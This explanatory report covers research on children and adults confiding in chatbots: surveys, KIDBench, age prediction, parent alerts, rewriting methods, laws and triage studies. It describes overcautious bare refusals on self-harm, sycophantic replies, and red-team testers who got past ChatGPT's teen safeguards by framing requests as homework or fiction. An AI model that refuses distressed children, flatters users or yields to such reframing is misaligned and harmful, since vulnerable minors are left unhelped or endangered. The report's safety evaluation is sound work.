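| 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 | November 2025 | Has ever asked a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| 39,761 Ontario pupils in grades 4 to 12 | May 2025 to March 2026 | Has turned to a chatbot for help with feelings or advice about relationships | 21% |
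| 5,500 American pupils aged 9 to 17 | Published in 2026 | Uses chatbots for schoolwork and also as companions or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed | Nearly two thirds |
| More than 2,000 middle schoolers in one American state | Reported in October 2026 | Would rather interact with an AI than with a human peer | Two to four children per classroom |

A girl who asks ChatGPT how to answer a friend's angry text would count in the Ontario survey. She would count in the RAND survey if she was upset at the time, but she might answer no in Pew's because she wouldn't call it emotional support.

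The RAND survey also included 18- to 21-year-olds, 24.1% of whom had asked a chatbot for such advice. They made up 40% of the weighted sample, so the survey's overall figure implies a rate of about 16% among those aged 12 to 17, which is much closer to Pew's 12%.

Prinstein's figure is the hardest to interpret. Two to four children in a class of 25 is 8 to 16%, but a child can prefer chatbots to classmates without confiding in either. At the end of October, NPR reported that a study of middle schoolers in one state, by researchers at Prinstein's university, was still awaiting publication. That study probably used the same survey as Prinstein's figure.

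Survey estimates of regular use also differ. Education Week (2026) reports that 10% of teenagers and young adults use AI at least weekly to talk through something emotional or get mental health support. The RAND figures imply about 3%.

These surveys tell us more about how many children use chatbots than about what they ask. NPR interviewed Arjun Sharda, a 15-year-old in Texas who was so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be all right. A 17-year-old in Massachusetts asks for help deciding what to do first when she has too many tasks. Other requests are more private. Prinstein said that the children in his survey used chatbots "for reasons they would not share with their parents and teachers".

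### Is the number growing?

RAND's previous survey put the share at 13.1% (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*). RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the change as a rise of more than 40% in a year, but the surveys were about nine months apart, since the earlier one ran in February and March 2025.

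Some of the rise may come from a change in wording. The first survey asked about feeling sad, angry or nervous, and the second added "stressed". A pupil with several deadlines in a week might call herself stressed but not sad, angry or nervous.

Regular use doesn't seem to have grown. The share of all respondents who sought such advice at least monthly was 8.6% in the first survey and 8.2% in the second. Among those who sought such advice at all, a larger group in the second survey, the monthly share fell from 65.5% to 42.8%. The additional people had therefore asked only occasionally, as one would expect if they had just tried it or if the new wording brought in milder cases.

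### The link with emotional difficulties

The Ontario pupils also filled in a questionnaire about symptoms such as anxiety and low mood. Of those who had confided in a chatbot, 57.7% scored above a clinical threshold, compared with 29.2% of the others. *Titkos pszichológus a zsebben*, a Hungarian article on the research (Horváth, 2026), explains that a score above the threshold makes an anxiety or depressive disorder likely but is not a diagnosis.

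The first group was therefore about twice as likely to have serious difficulties. After the researchers adjusted for demographic differences, loneliness, the feeling of mattering to others and use of AI for schoolwork, the prevalence was still 26% higher. If 29% of otherwise similar pupils were above the threshold, about 37% of those who confided in a chatbot would be above it.

Distressed children seeking out chatbots could explain all of this. By the same figures, about 35% of pupils with serious difficulties had confided in a chatbot, compared with 14% of the rest. Unhappy children might well look for comfort two and a half times as often as happy ones, even if chatbots had no effect on them.

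Adjusting for loneliness doesn't rule this out, because two equally lonely children can differ in how anxious they are, and the more anxious one has more reason to ask for help. The adjustment could also hide real harm. If talking to a chatbot makes a child lonelier, and loneliness makes the child depressed, adjusting for loneliness removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

Medical Dialogues' *Seeking emotional support from generative AI may signal psychological distress in kids* also reports that pupils who used AI more for schoolwork tended to have more emotional problems. This suggests that a shared cause, such as falling behind at school, may explain some of the link. The researchers did not detect a difference between younger and older pupils in how strongly confiding in AI was associated with emotional difficulties.

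Surveys that follow the same children over time can show whether distress or chatbot use came first. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) describes one such study of Chinese adolescents, in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data from other researchers suggest the link may run both ways. So far, there is more evidence that distress leads young people to use chatbots than that chatbots cause their distress.

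Confiding in a chatbot is therefore a useful warning sign, whatever its effects. A teacher who learns that a pupil does this has reason to ask how the pupil is doing. But about four in ten of the Ontario pupils who had confided in a chatbot were below the clinical threshold.

### What differs by age

The same chatbot reply might affect a child more than an adult. Developmental research supports some of the reasons usually given for this, but applying that research to chatbots is often an inference.

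Children may mistake a chatbot for a person. Children and Screens' *Chatbots, AI Companions, and Youth*, a summary of research from October 2026, reports that children attribute human qualities to AI agents, which can lead to attachment, and that their trust grows with use. Children who know that a chatbot is not a person may still be at risk, since many of the adults closest to their AI companions in Sahandi and Banks's study did not believe their companions had minds.

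Children also have less practice in weighing advice. Developmental psychologists have long held that children of about 7 to 11 can reason about rules and consequences but still need concrete guidance. Nagata and colleagues say adolescents may be more likely than adults to accept what an AI tells them without question. This is a hypothesis, but it is plausible, since a 12-year-old has had few friendships to compare with the one a chatbot is calling unhealthy.

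The evidence that adolescents need approval is stronger. Nagata and colleagues write that adolescents are especially sensitive to peers while the brain networks involved in self-control are still maturing. They also cite an experiment showing that a program can sway adolescents toward or away from risk. Participants took more risks when a virtual character encouraged them to and fewer when it discouraged them.

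The main sycophancy experiments tested adults, so it is unknown whether flattery from a chatbot sways children and teenagers more than it sways adults. Younger participants in the British advice trial followed GPT-4o's suggestions more often than older ones, but all were adults.

Finally, fewer people may be able to correct a chatbot's bad advice. Of the young people in the RAND survey who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, 63.3% had told nobody about it, 28.0% had told a friend and 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor. Many parents don't know that their children use chatbots at all. In Pew Research Center's survey, 64% of teenagers said they used chatbots, but only 51% of parents said their teenager did.

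McBain and colleagues know of no comparable figures on how often young people tell their parents about advice from a human professional, and adults may be just as secretive. But a child who keeps quiet has fewer alternatives, because a 12-year-old normally needs an adult's help to make a doctor's appointment or leave a frightening home, which an adult can usually do alone.

Teenagers' age adds to the risk because mental disorders most often begin at about 14 and a half, according to Nagata and colleagues. A teenager may therefore describe the first signs of an illness to a chatbot before anyone else has noticed them.

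### A safety test for ages 7 to 11

Most safety tests for language models look for answers that would harm anyone. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, tested whether answers also suit children aged 7 to 11. Their benchmark, KIDBench, has 50 questions on each of ten topics:

- sexual content and boundaries
- self-harm and mental health
- physical health and safety
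- hate and bias
- family and friends
- online safety and privacy
- aggression and bullying
- right and wrong
- conduct at school
- ordinary requests for information

The researchers based the questions on situations that parents, teachers and childcare workers had described online. They tested 13 models, most of them small or fast versions, including GPT-5-Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and several from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored each answer from 1 to 5 on qualities such as safe content, language a child can follow, emotional support and suitable limits.

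Scores depended heavily on whether the question or system prompt indicated that the user was a child. Without any such clue, the models' average scores ranged from 2.74 to 3.31. Wording that suggested the user was probably a child raised scores by 0.89 points on average. When the system prompt gave the user's age as 7 to 11, scores were 1.67 points higher than without any clue, and every model scored above 3.8. The best, Qwen-3.6-27B, scored 4.98.

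When questions gave no clue that a child was asking, the judge found 88.0% of the answers unsuited to a child's stage of development. These low scores don't mean that the models were reckless, because a model with no sign that the user is a child will naturally write for an adult. An explanation of divorce that covers property and custody is reasonable for a 40-year-old but useless to an 8-year-old. The scores measure how well the answers suit a child when the chatbot has no information about the user's age, which is why companies want to collect it.

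Other failures are more serious. On self-harm, 83.8% of the answers refused without giving adequate guidance, so a child who had finally mentioned it would have learned only that the chatbot wouldn't discuss it. Of 65 answers to questions in which a parent or relative might be causing harm, only 30.8% explicitly recommended an adult who was not involved, and 24.6% recommended a parent or family member without qualification. Talking to a parent is good advice for most children, but it could be dangerous for a boy whose father hits him.

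Models also scored lower in Urdu than in English, Mandarin or Hindi, and some of the smaller models scored much lower.

### Five questions in a row

Arif and colleagues also ran 100 conversations in which a model played a child who asked five questions. Answers tended to get worse as the conversation went on, especially from the smaller Llama, Gemma and Qwen models and from Llama-3.3-70B. The closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were more stable. Telling a model the child's age improved its answers throughout but did not detectably slow the decline.

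As the child kept asking, the models became less supportive and fell back on stock refusals. They did not generally give more harmful information, so a filter that checked only for dangerous content would miss a change that a frightened child would notice.

The largest reported drop is 0.959 points, measured from the first answer to the worst of the next four. This exaggerates the decline, because the worst of four answers would usually score below the first even if quality varied only at random. The downward trend across all five turns is better evidence of a decline.

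The main weakness of KIDBench is that Arif and colleagues did not check the scores from its judge, DeepSeek, directly against scores from human experts. However, a child psychologist and a second reviewer with training in psychology approved the questions and scoring criteria. The simulated child is also only moderately convincing. Human raters found 70% of its questions clearly childlike and another 26% childlike with minor problems.

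The researchers also trained their own model, KIDLlama, to answer children. Three human raters each judged 90 comparisons between KIDLlama and Qwen-3.6-27B, the top scorer, and each preferred KIDLlama in 53 to 56 of them. This suggests that developers can train even a small model to give children better answers.

### Teenagers and companion apps

KIDBench doesn't cover teenagers or companion apps. A 15-year-old with an eating disorder might ask a companion chatbot how to lose weight, and an answer written for an 8-year-old would not help. Nagata and colleagues write that several studies have recorded chatbots encouraging risky, antisocial or otherwise harmful behaviour, including in conversations with adolescents. They also report concerns that publicly available chatbots assess risk badly and respond inadequately in a crisis.

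Such examples show that a chatbot can fail a teenager, but not how often this happens. To estimate the rate, researchers would have to give the same health problems to assistants and companion apps, in the form teenagers use, and have clinicians judge the answers.

According to *Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support* (Moore, Kelly and Dvir, 2026), teenagers mostly seek support from general-purpose assistants, which nobody designed or validated for it. The trials that found benefits from Therabot and similar products tested adults, so they are weak evidence about a 14-year-old using ChatGPT.

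### What young people get from it

Moore, Kelly and Dvir, clinicians who work with adolescents, give the example of a girl who lies awake at 2 a.m. worrying about a friend. She doesn't want to wake her parents, so she tells a chatbot, and 20 minutes later she is calm enough to sleep. This would be hard to call a harm, as long as she can still talk to her friend the next day.

Young people give similar reasons themselves. Hopelab's *Lessons From The Field AI Emotional Support* (2026), which drew on conversations with teenagers and young adults, found that some used chatbots to avoid burdening other people, especially friends. Horváth reports that Ryan McBain, who led the RAND surveys, told a medical journal that young people can tell a chatbot things they would be ashamed to tell a parent or doctor. Tracy Vaillancourt, one of the Ontario researchers, compared asking an anonymous chatbot an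 embarrassing question at 15 with asking a 45-year-old.

Children who confide in a chatbot have only partial privacy, because a company may store what they hide from their parents. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of teenagers who had used companion chatbots had shared personal information with one, such as their real name, location or secrets, according to Education Week (2025).

In the RAND survey, 91.7% of users called the advice at least somewhat helpful, but only 25.0% called it very helpful, and the researchers warn that the ratings may reflect flattery rather than good advice. MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* describes another survey in which about half of young users were neutral or negative about the support. Those who used AI instead of professional care were especially dissatisfied. The two results are compatible if many people who answer "somewhat helpful"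 would answer "neutral" when given that option.

A chatbot could also be a first step towards help. A boy who has typed "I think I'm depressed" may find it easier to say aloud. In the RAND survey, about 70% of the young people who had asked chatbots for mental health advice had not discussed their mental health with a doctor in the previous six months, though some of them will not have needed to. This shows that chatbots reach young people whom doctors don't. The survey doesn't show that any of them went on to see a doctor, and an expert quoted by MindSite News says chatbots don't connect users to formal care.

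Daphne Korczak, a child psychiatrist who worked on the Ontario study, asks whether a chatbot helps a child work through a quarrel or takes away a chance to turn to another person. The answer probably depends on what the chatbot writes at the end of the conversation. It could help a 13-year-old word an apology to his father, which would help the family while keeping his conversation private. But if it only tells him that his anger is justified, he may keep avoiding his father.

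### What parents think

Parents are much less positive. In Pew Research Center's survey, 58% would not be okay with their teenager getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot, and 18% would. For help with schoolwork, 58% would be okay with it.

Parents are also wary of AI as a treatment. In November 2025, researchers at Harvard, Boston Children's Hospital and RAND surveyed 572 parents of children aged 5 to 17. *Mental health chatbots for kids?* (Powell, 2026) reports that 76% were not too comfortable or not at all comfortable with AI-powered treatment for their children. Parents whose child had received behavioural therapy in the past year were more comfortable with it. Everyday use of chatbots made no detectable difference, so familiarity alone may not change parents' minds.

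Parents cared most about accurate diagnosis, empathy, a medical professional's recommendation, and confidentiality. Cost, flexible scheduling and waiting times mattered less, although chatbots have their clearest advantages there. Parents' priorities might change after a few months on a waiting list. Powell cites a report from Massachusetts that young patients waited an average of four months for assessment, therapy or help with medication.

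Parents and children may also mean different things by confidentiality. A mother may want to keep her son's diagnosis from advertisers, while he wants to keep it from her. Neither her unease nor his satisfaction shows whether chatbots harm or help children. But if she forbids him to confide in a chatbot, he may join the majority who tell nobody. Vaillancourt recommends an open conversation, without judgement, about why the child turned to a chatbot.

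### What no study has followed

No study has yet followed children who confide in chatbots over several years. Most of the evidence comes from one-time surveys, as Nagata and colleagues point out. Nobody knows whether a girl who takes every quarrel to a chatbot at 11 will find it harder to settle one with a friend at 16, or whether she will be better at explaining her feelings. Nobody knows either whether early use speeds or delays professional care for children with a mental illness.

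Maheux has called for long-term research that combines records of what children do with what they report, according to Contemporary Pediatrics (2026). Such research would have to start when children are young, to measure their mood and friendships before they first confide in a chatbot. NPR reports that nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have already used a chatbot.

A study that recruited 9-year-olds in 2027 would have to run until 2036 to follow them to age 18, and by then developers would have replaced every model the children had started with. Researchers could get answers sooner by adding questions about chatbots to studies that already follow children from year to year, because those studies have records from before the children began using chatbots.

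## Checking ages, telling parents and changing answers for minors

Companies and lawmakers are trying to protect minors without waiting for long-term research. Most of their safeguards work only if the company knows that a user is a minor, but a child can enter a false date of birth.

### Estimating a user's age

Users who give an age of 13 to 17 when they sign up get ChatGPT for Teens, a set of stricter settings that OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026. For everyone else, a program estimates whether the user is under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the program uses the age of the account, when the person is active during the day, how their use changes over time and the age they gave. The company's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists general conversation topics. If OpenAI isn't confident about someone's age, it applies the teen settings.

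An adult the program classifies as a teenager can prove their age to Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie or an official identity document. Persona deletes the image within seven days, and OpenAI never receives it. Some adults still object. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* quotes one who would rather delete the account than send a selfie. A 14-year-old misclassified as an adult has no reason to report the mistake, so complaints reveal only the cases where adults are mistaken for teenagers.

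Suppose a chatbot has a million users, 100,000 of them minors. The table shows the results of a hypothetical age detector at two settings.

| Invented setting | Minors missed | Adults restricted | Adults as a share of everyone in teen mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 10% of minors, wrongly flags 3% of adults | 10,000 | 27,000 | 23% |
| Misses 2% of minors, wrongly flags 12% of adults | 2,000 | 108,000 | 52% |

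The stricter setting protects 8,000 more minors and restricts 81,000 more adults, about ten for each extra minor. If half of all the adults it restricts then prove their age, 54,000 people have to hand over a photo of their face or an identity document.

The real error rate may be close to the rate in the first row. In March 2026, The Decoder cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's system had misclassified minors as adults in about 12% of cases. According to the same report, about 100 million minors used the service each week, so about 12 million of them could have been using the adult version.

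Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes a test of whether ChatGPT would notice that a user was a minor. Testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, sent about 1,000 messages in a week from accounts registered to adults. They wrote about puberty and middle-school homework, and eventually said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT replied with a remark about what 13-year-olds are like, but the accounts stayed in the adult version.

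The test used only a few week-old accounts, so it can't establish an error rate, and a longer history might have changed the result. But it shows that the chatbot can respond to a user's age even when the account hasn't been switched to the teen settings. OpenAI could turn on those settings whenever a user plainly states that they are a minor. Some adults would be switched by mistake, for instance while writing dialogue for a child, but they could reverse this with a selfie.

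### What parents are told

Parents can link their account to their teenager's, but Common Sense Media points out that this helps only if they know about the feature, take the time to set it up and get the teenager's permission. Once the accounts are linked, parents can block use at certain hours or turn off features such as voice and image generation, but they can't read the chats, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. If the teenager removes the link, the parent gets a notice (The Decoder).

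Parents may also get an alert. Software looks for signs that the teenager might hurt themselves, including signs of an eating disorder, and a small team of trained reviewers decides whether to contact the parent. The alert does not include the conversation, so a reviewer may know more about what the teenager wrote than the parent does.

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested these alerts before and after the August launch. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated on 7 October 2026, reports that testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no alerts were sent. Some of these conversations lasted an hour. Alerts came only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, four in all according to Fowler. The Institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message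 is.

A news report on the same assessment, Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), makes the failure look worse than it was. One alert can cover a whole evening of messages, so 450 prompts should produce far fewer than 450 alerts. The number of accounts where a parent should have received an alert but didn't is more informative. OpenAI disputed the findings. It also disclosed after the tests that alerts can take several hours to start working on a newly linked account, though Fowler says some failures came well after those first hours.

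### Two silent accounts out of four

In another widely reported result, two of four linked parent accounts received no warning during high-risk conversations. The result comes from *Safety Not Found*, a November 2026 report by the Center for Countering Digital Harm, an advocacy group called the Center for Countering Digital Hate until this year. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes the method in detail.

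The researchers set up four free accounts for 13-year-olds, one each in Britain, Ireland, the United States and Canada. They linked each to a parent account and waited at least a day. Between 13 and 16 October, they asked the same 30 questions from every account, each in a new conversation. The questions were about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. The British and Irish parents got a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm, and the Irish parent later got another. The American and Canadian parents got no warnings, although the researchers kept checking for at least five days. No parent received a warning about eating disorders or drugs.

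The early warnings count against the Institute's explanation, because these accounts were too new to have weeks of history. The waiting period may matter more, since a day is longer than the several hours that OpenAI says activation can take. But that doesn't explain why two of the four accounts produced no alert. With one account per country, the difference could come from local settings, a reviewer's judgement or chance. Two alerts on four accounts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The test does show that a parent who gets no alert can't assume all is well.

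The researchers rated 49 of the 120 first replies (41%) as harmful, meaning that they enabled or normalised dangerous behaviour. They then spent up to 20 minutes on each of the other 71 questions, often presenting it as homework or fiction, and got harmful answers to another 49, bringing the total to 98 (82%). Some harmful replies included crisis numbers or warnings. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) describes one case in which ChatGPT said it couldn't write menus for dangerously low calorie limits and then gave hypothetical ones.

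These percentages measure how well the safeguards resist someone trying to defeat them, not how often an ordinary teenager gets a harmful answer. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and objected that researchers don't apply the method consistently across companies' products.

### When the parent is the danger

Suppose a father has linked his ChatGPT account to his 15-year-old son's, and the son tells ChatGPT that his father beats him and that he no longer wants to be alive. The alert is designed to go to the father. It won't quote the conversation, but the father will learn from it that his son has been confiding in the chatbot, and he may beat the boy to find out what he said. Yet if the alert fails, nobody will learn that the boy is in danger.

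The case for telling parents is strong in most families. A parent can sit with a child through the night, make the house safer and get a doctor, none of which a chatbot can do. In the RAND survey, most young people who had sought a chatbot's advice had told nobody, so an alert may be the only way an adult finds out. Therapists also break confidentiality when a young patient's life is at risk.

The case for confidentiality is partly practical, because teenagers, like adults, may say less if they expect an alert. They may also have good reason to keep some questions from a parent, such as those about sexuality. A false alarm is also hard to undo, because the parent can't forget it.

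Neither argument justifies sending the boy's alert to his father. A reviewer who has read that a parent is violent should be able to contact someone else. OpenAI already lets adults name a trusted contact, and a teenager could name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, when the accounts are linked. A teenager could invent an accusation to stop a worried parent from being told, but the reviewer doesn't have to decide whether it is true. That is the job of child protection services, and in the meantime another adult would know that the boy is suicidal.

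The chatbot's own advice also matters in such a case. When the Institute's clinical reviewers thought a prompt called for a crisis resource, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of replies before the August launch and 23% afterwards. Referrals to a specific kind of professional fell from 68% to 58%, while advice to talk to a trusted adult became more common. That change may be acceptable for many teenagers, but the boy may not have a trusted adult at home, and a hotline would give him someone outside the family to talk to. The new teen settings did not necessarily cause the decline, because OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model over the summer.

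### Rules for how a chatbot treats a teenager

OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec in December 2025. These principles put a teenager's safety ahead of other aims, such as giving the fullest answer, and favour support from people offline. The model should treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults. An updated version quoted in the Institute's assessment also bars the model from suggesting it has feelings for the user, claiming to be conscious, or taking part in first-person sexual or violent roleplay.

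The Institute found that ChatGPT refused sexual roleplay, but its answers about friendship were no better after the launch. When a tester wrote that friends said she talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." ChatGPT doesn't claim to have feelings there, so the reply may satisfy the narrower rules, but it works against the aim of sending teenagers back to their friends.

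Rules for schoolwork were easier to get around. Parents can set Study Hours, when new chats start in study mode. During those hours, ChatGPT offered testers a button to show the answer 43% of the time. Pupils could also leave study mode by deleting a tag at the start of the message.

### Rewriting bad answers

A company can also correct a reply after the model has written it. *CR4T* (An, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) describes a method that replaces both unsafe answers and bare refusals. A refusal can itself be a failure, as most of the KIDBench answers about self-harm were.

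CR4T first sorts the teenager's message into one of five areas: sex and boundaries, abuse and hostility, self-harm and distress, risky or illegal behaviour, and drugs or alcohol. The chatbot then writes its usual answer. If detectors find neither unsafe content nor a refusal, the answer goes out unchanged. Otherwise, a language model rewrites it using that area's rules on what to remove and what to add. For self-harm, it removes any practical detail, acknowledges the distress and encourages the teenager to seek support.

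The researchers tested it on 513 prompts with four small open models. Of the 2,052 replies, 237 were refusals and only 25 were unsafe.

| Model | Refused or unsafe replies | Successfully rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99 | 95 (96%) |
| Mistral-7B | 66 | 46 (70%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91 | 31 (34%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| All | 262 | 177 (68%) |

The share of unsafe replies fell from 1.2% to 0.4%. Rewriting every reply worked less well, and it raised Llama's refusal rate from 17.4% to 24.8%. A model that tends to refuse may also refuse the rewriting task, which would also explain Llama's poor result in the table.

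Two language models rated the rewritten replies as more constructive, at 4.09 out of 5 compared with 3.65 before, but no teenagers or clinicians rated them. Llama Guard, which detects unsafe content, is a general-purpose filter, so the 1.2% probably leaves out replies that are acceptable for an adult but wrong for a 14-year-old. The program that sorts messages also picks the wrong area about 15% of the time, and the rewrite then follows the wrong rules. The evidence for CR4T is strongest for fixing unhelpful refusals and much weaker for fixing unsafe replies, because the test started with only 25 unsafe replies.

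### Character.AI closes its chats to minors

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would remove open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November, rather than change the chatbots' answers. Until then, they could chat for up to two hours a day. Even after the change, they could use the app to make things such as stories and videos.

The company was then facing several lawsuits. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in a Florida federal court in October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III, who had died by suicide that February at age 14. She alleged that he had become dependent on the app's characters, that they had drawn him into sexual conversations, and that they had failed to protect him when he spoke of suicide.

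The defendants argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claims. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech, and she allowed claims that treat the app as a defectively designed product. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. As a result, no jury decided whether the app had contributed to the boy's death, and no higher court reviewed the ruling on speech.

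A ban means the company doesn't have to judge each conversation, and it protects against harms that develop slowly, such as dependence, which no filter on single replies can catch. It also takes the app away from teenagers who were using it harmlessly and separates some from characters they were attached to. A ban depends on age checks more heavily than any other safeguard does, because a minor whom the detector misses gets the full adult product without any teen settings.

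### Laws in the United States

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. This could include ChatGPT as well as companion apps. The company must make clear that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think it is. It must also publish a procedure for handling talk of suicide, including referral to a crisis service. If the company knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and it must take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

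The word "knows" limits the protection, because a company may owe no break reminder to a 13-year-old whom its detector misclassifies as an adult. A court might have to decide whether a company knows a user's age when its chatbot has just acknowledged that age, as ChatGPT did with the Institute's testers.

New York's companion law, in force since 5 November 2025, covers users of every age, so companies don't need to check ages to comply. Companies must have a procedure for detecting suicidal talk and referring the user for help. They must also tell users at the start that the chatbot is not human, and repeat this at least every three hours during continued use. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Few people will see the three-hour reminders, since even the social users in Sahandi and Banks's study averaged less than an hour a day.

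California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, in October 2025. It would have kept companion chatbots from minors unless the company could show that they were not foreseeably capable of certain harms, and Newsom feared this would amount to a ban. A Washington State law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 also restricts manipulative techniques for keeping minors engaged. These could include the clingy farewell messages that De Freitas and colleagues recorded.

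The GUARD Act, a bipartisan U.S. Senate bill, would ban companion chatbots for minors and require age verification. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into how chatbots interact with minors (Fortune, 2025), which can lead to enforcement.

States have so far acted mainly through older, broader laws. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026 under its consumer protection law. Oregon sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it had endangered children and misled parents about ChatGPT's safety, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). TechRepublic reports that a court in New Mexico ordered Meta in August to overhaul its protections for teenagers, including those involving AI chatbots. States don't need a new chatbot law to claim that a company misled parents, and the failed alerts may be useful evidence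 for such a claim.

### Rules in other countries

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that exploit a person's age to distort their behaviour in harmful ways. Since August 2026, it has also required chatbots to disclose that they are AI where this isn't obvious. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority used an older privacy law to fine the company behind Replika €5 million, partly for having no effective way to check users' ages.

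Britain's Online Safety Act requires services to protect children from harmful content, but it was written for social media and search engines. It covers chatbots that search the web, produce pornography or let users share content with one another, but not those that only hold private conversations. The government said in February 2026 that it would close this gap. Ofcom, the regulator, has used its existing powers over pornography to investigate the age checks of Novi, which runs an AI companion service.

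Australian industry codes in force since March 2026 require companion chatbot companies to keep sexual material and content that encourages self-harm away from children, and to check ages where there is a risk of either. Breaches can bring penalties of up to A$49.5 million. In October 2025, the regulator used its legal powers to make four such companies, including Character.AI, explain how they protect children.

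China's rules on humanlike AI services, in force since July 2026, forbid companies from offering minors virtual relatives or partners. This ban depends on the kind of relationship rather than on individual replies, so it would apply to a chatbot girlfriend that never wrote anything explicit. The rules are too new to have much of an enforcement record.

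## Patients who ask chatbots about illness and treatment

Age checks don't protect adults who ask chatbots about symptoms such as chest pain. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other professional. For about one in eight American adults, then, a chatbot's answer may affect whether they seek care.

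### From symptoms to action

Suppose a man suddenly gets the worst headache of his life and asks a chatbot about it. He has to describe it, the chatbot has to work out what it could be and how urgent it is, and he has to understand the reply and act on it. If he writes only "bad headache, could it be stress?", the chatbot may miss a bleed in the brain. If the chatbot mentions a bleed halfway down a long answer that also suggests rest, he may remember only the advice to rest, and so reach hospital a day late.

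In the randomised study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios written by doctors. They asked participants which conditions might be involved and what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, but the data are from August to October 2024.

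| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The first drop came partly from participants leaving out details. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message lacked information the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

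The second drop came from the participants. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants then listed, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using them did so at most 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using the models.

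Participants were acting out a scenario, and someone in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully, or panic and describe them worse. Newer models have replaced all three that were tested. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether their users would do better. Developers can't find out by simulating patients, because when the researchers had language models play the participants, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did.

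### How urgent does ChatGPT Health think it is?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health feature for consumers, in January 2026. A month later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues published *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 60 cases in 16 versions each and made ChatGPT Health choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours and going to the emergency department now. They reported that it underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies and recommended seeing a doctor in 65% of the cases that could have been monitored at home.

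The 52% figure represents 33 errors in 64 answers, which covered only two cases of severe asthma attack and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate check on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, ChatGPT Health made no such error in 128 answers. It seems to identify textbook emergencies but do worse when the danger lies in how a condition is likely to develop.

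Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) replied with *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They ran the same 60 cases on six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and varied the wording of the case and the form of the answer. The table gives the results for the four emergency cases.

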